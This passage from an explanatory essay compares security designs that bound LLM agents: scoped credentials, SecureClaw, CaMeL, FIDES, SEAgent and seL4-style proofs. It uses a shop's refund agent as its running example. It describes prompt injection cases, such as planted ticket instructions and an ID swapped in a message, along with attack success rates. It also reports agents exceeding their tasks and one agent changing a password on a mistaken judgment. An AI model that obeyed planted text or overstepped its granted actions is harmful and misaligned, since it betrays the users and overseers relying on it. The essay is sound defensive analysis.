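The simplest design gives the agent a new credential for each ticket. When a logged-in customer sends a ticket, a dispatcher program that the agent cannot reach issues the credential. The credential names the customer, her order and the $50 limit, and it expires when the ticket closes. The record service and the payment service check every request against it. If the model requests another customer's order, the record service rejects the request, regardless of what is written in the ticket.

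The shop can then prove that, during one ticket, the agent reads only that customer's orders and pays at most $50 on one of them. The proof assumes that the login identifies the right person, that both services check every request correctly, and that the agent cannot access any other credential.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) goes further and approves each request separately. A trusted program computes a keyed fingerprint of the whole request, including the caller, the session and the recipient. The program that executes the request recomputes the fingerprint and refuses if anything has changed, or if the approval is too old or already used. The agent also receives reference numbers in place of sensitive data, with a short summary of each item. At the shop, the agent could tell a courier's tool to deliver to "address 42" without seeing the street.

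With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.64%, or 4 out of 629. When Ma and Schmid assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely, the system rejected all 25 forged, altered or reused approvals and accepted all four legitimate ones. It also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 68 to 59 out of 97.

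A low attack success rate can also come from a model that happens to refuse. In *The Same Zero* (2026), stronger instructions to the model stopped every attack in the researchers' own tests but let 1.9% succeed on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) removes this uncertainty by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already produced it. The shop could do the same by sending its payment service the worst requests its engineers can think of, with no model involved.

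An agent that writes code needs a different kind of limit, because nobody can list its programs in advance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's program only if it passes a type check, an automatic test for certain kinds of error before the program starts. The developer writes the agent's rights into the types. The developer could, for example, start one sub-agent per customer, each with access only to that customer's data. A sub-agent can start others only with the same rights or fewer. Any rule that the programming language enforces for all programs that pass the check also covers every tool the agent builds by writing such programs.

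### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

A narrow credential limits what an attacker can gain, but the agent still decides what to do while reading the attacker's text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values in a fixed format. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

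CaMeL normally trusts the user's request, but the shop can't treat a ticket that way because the customer may be the attacker. The shop's own standing instruction has to be the trusted request, and the plan might be:

1. Fetch the ticket, and fetch the order that belongs to the logged-in customer.
2. Have the quarantined model classify the ticket as "damaged", "missing" or "other".
3. If the item is damaged, costs at most $50 and has had no refund, pay the refund.
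4. Send the reply that matches the outcome.

Because the plan is nearly the same for every ticket, an engineer could review it once. A planted instruction to call another tool has no effect, since only the quarantined model reads it. The instruction can still change the classification, and so change which branch of the plan runs.

If the quarantined model also drafts the reply, a fraudster's link could end up in it. CaMeL deals with this by tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. The shop's rule could reject any reply containing a link that came from a ticket.

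These rules matter as much as the fixed plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The message also contained a planted instruction that replaced the ID with the attacker's. CaMeL followed the correct plan and gave the attacker access. A rule against using IDs from messages would have prevented this but also blocked the owner's request.

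CaMeL therefore guarantees that planted text cannot add calls to the plan and that every call satisfies the rules, provided the interpreter works correctly and the tags and rules are right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that writing the plans in a restricted form of Python prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, explains that developers also have to describe the format of each tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes the plan before seeing any results.

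The protection is strong, but it prevents many ordinary tasks from being completed. Ma and Schmid found that CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 18 of 48 tasks completed with the rules switched on, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports 31.0% completed, with 99.3% of attacks blocked. All three papers promote competing systems. Nikolaou and colleagues, who were extending CaMeL and had less reason to understate its performance, ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

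Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Software converts the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and searches it for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. This allows rules about things that must happen, which a check on single calls can't express. For the shop, one such rule would be:

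Always (claim unsettled ⇒ eventually (case passed to staff)).

The software would reject any plan that could end with an unsettled claim and no handover. In a test with seven rules for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans written to break them, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds, not how often agents need it. The check also cannot establish that the staff will read the case once they have it.

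### Labels that follow the data

A fixed plan suits refunds, but some agents have to decide on the next step after seeing the last result. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent work step by step and labels all its data. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted. The other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If S is the set of people who may read a value and R is the set who would receive it, FIDES can require

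R ⊆ S

before any call that sends the value. A further rule blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take them.

The second rule, applied strictly, would stop the support agent from paying any refund, because every refund depends on a ticket. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text. The harness stores the ticket under a name such as `ticket_1` and gives the main model only that name. The main model can then query a quarantined model about whether the ticket reports a broken item, with the answer restricted to "yes" or "no". The answer is still untrusted, and the customer may have lied about the item, but a yes or no cannot carry a new instruction, so the shop can let a refund depend on it.

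Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy: the agent cannot copy confidential data directly to anyone not allowed to read it. The proof does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent opened one courier's website for city addresses and another's for rural ones, each courier could infer which kind of address it was, even though no request contained the address. Costa and colleagues deliberately excluded such leaks because preventing them all would block too much ordinary work. They also assume that labels are correct and tool descriptions are trustworthy.

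In their attack tests with GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policy checks. FIDES with its checks switched off still allowed 21 attacks, and with the checks on it allowed none. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none, so the checks provide the security, while the hiding lets the agent get more work done despite them. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

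| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings falls from 84% to 50%. The paper's summary gives a loss of only 6.3%, but that figure is for a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks off, so it includes the effect of hidden text but leaves out any loss from the checks that the guarantee requires. The tested version also lacked the yes-or-no answers, which the support agent would need for every refund.

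Doshi and colleagues, who proposed the hazard analysis of the calendar agent, would require every Model Context Protocol server to supply the labels, declaring what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trusted. Software outside the agent would then apply four kinds of rule. At the shop, it could block replies that contain a delivery address, require a handover for every unsettled claim, allow standard replies automatically, and ask a clerk about a customer's third lost parcel in a month. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built this software, and labels from an unknown server would be only as reliable as whoever wrote them.

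### Rules that the agent cannot change

Ji and colleagues introduced SEAgent in January 2026. It applies mandatory access control to agents, which means that the agents cannot override its rules. SEAgent builds a graph of each run, with an arrow wherever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trusted. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of forbidden patterns.

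One of its standard rules blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes a sensitive change. If the shop labelled its tickets and refund tool accurately, this rule would block every refund, but labelling the tickets as trusted would remove the rule's protection against them. The shop would have to write an exception for refunds and rely on the payment service's limit. The rule would still be useful if an engineer later gave the agent a tool for changing customers' passwords.

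SEAgent can guarantee that no call on a forbidden path runs if the labels are correct and the graph includes every flow of information. This guarantee is weaker than the non-acquisition claim, because SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. To support that claim, the shop would have to block every action it had not expressly allowed. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, but OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs in July without any outside attacker.

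In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. They measured its effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank. In one version of the test, SEAgent did slightly better than an unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but worse on tasks that needed two (71.3% against 79.3%). With its memory system on, it scored 50.0% on the two-tool tasks, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues also report good results for teams of agents, but they switched off the security rules for those tests, so the results don't show how the rules affect the teams' performance.

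### What a complete proof covers

Passing a test doesn't prove that a reference monitor's code is correct. The best-known proof of such code is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls how all other programs use a computer's memory and devices. In 2009, Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools for it.

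Sewell and colleagues extended this work in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011). Given a policy that specifies which parts of a system may affect which others, they prove that a program can change only what the policy allows and cannot gain rights beyond it. This proves the non-acquisition claim for any program on a single computer, however hostile. The undecidability result does not rule out such a proof, because the proof covers only one kernel and only policies under which separate parts cannot pass rights to each other.

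The proof assumes that the hardware works as documented and that the compiler translated the C code correctly. It also assumes that the assembly code and start-up code are correct, and that the initial set-up matches the policy. It does not cover devices that write to memory without going through the processor. Later work removed some of these assumptions, for example by checking the compiler's output. The 2011 proof also covers only what programs can change. A separate proof in 2013 covered what they can learn, but excluded leaks through timing.

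If the shop ran its harness and its payment service as separate parts of a system on seL4, the proof could show that the harness cannot overwrite the record of past refunds. It would not show that the payment service adds up those refunds correctly, because the service's code runs on top of the kernel. The shop would need a second proof for that code, which would be much smaller if the code that checks refunds were only a few hundred lines long. Neither proof would cover a bank or cloud service at the other end of the network.

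### What the rules can miss

A correct mechanism will enforce a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. The system in *The Same Zero* checked where an agent was sending things by looking for arguments called "recipient", "to", "account", "target" or "email". AgentDojo's email tool used the names "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. The shop could prove that such a check always examines the listed arguments and still let the agent email anyone.

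Labels can also be wrong about people. Suppose the shop labels a delivery address as readable by the account holder. When the man whose wife has left him writes from the account they still share, the system gives him her new address, even though R ⊆ S is true. The earlier rule that replies never state an address would protect her, because it does not depend on knowing who is asking.

An agent can also still do harm within the permissions it has been granted. In all four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw, the agent took an action that the rules allowed but applied it to the wrong person or object. With FIDES, a problem arose without an attack. A user asked an agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and therefore hidden from the agent, so it judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large payment was suspicious,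 and changed the password. This broke no rule because the agent had used only trusted data.

Designers often send doubtful cases to a person, who may approve them without reading. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Doshi and colleagues warn that frequent notices make people stop paying attention, though neither paper measures how often this happens. If the shop's rules referred 5% of tickets to a clerk, she would get 500 questions a day. SEAgent adds to the risk with an "always allow this pattern" button, because one careless click can create a permanent exception for every later run. The button also makes SEAgent's access control less mandatory than its name suggests, since users can change the policy themselves.

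All these designs work best when somebody can state in advance what the agent needs. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, which is broader than gaining a permission nobody granted. They acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown beforehand. Even the plan is hard to write for an assistant that operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. In *Agent-Sentry*'s tests, CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents, including one for shopping, because it could not turn their tasks into complete plans.

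### Whether to connect only agents that can be bounded

Doshi and colleagues would accept less autonomy and fewer completed tasks in return for guarantees. They recommend agents with narrow tasks and would keep agents out of some high-stakes settings entirely. Their best argument is that testing cannot replace a guarantee when even rare failures are unacceptable. The shop could not run enough tests to support its limit on disclosed addresses, and any results would not carry over to the next model. A check on outgoing replies still applies when the model changes, and it works the same way whether or not the model has recognized a test.

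The opposing view is that useful agents need broader rights and must therefore also be trustworthy. OpenAI roughly follows this view, relying more on alignment as its models gain access to internal systems. People buy an assistant to handle whatever tasks arise, and many of these require it to act on text written by strangers. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, which is what FIDES is built to prevent. If an agent fails at half its tasks, its users may switch the protection off. The best models have also become much harder to mislead. Since no rule stops all harm within an agent's permissions, developers need trustworthy models in any case.

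Better models may reduce the number of tasks that fail under these restrictions. Of the 97 tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, 22 failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A better model should fix many of those. Another 17 failed because both systems blocked the plan, and a better model can help with these only if a permitted plan exists. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, but it still blocked, by design, the banking tasks that required following instructions in a stranger's file.

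Developers can unblock some tasks by making deliberate exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* lets a programmer endorse particular untrusted data, which the system may then act on. Its agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but with some loss of security. The safety case has to justify each endorsement.

The support agent does not need many such decisions, because its task fits in a short plan. The case for broad access is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, but its developer can still limit the most damaging actions. The assistant could read and draft freely, but lose permission to send messages or make payments once it had read a stranger's text. Its owner would then have to send each email herself, which is a minor inconvenience for one email but defeats the purpose of an assistant bought to answer 300 a day.
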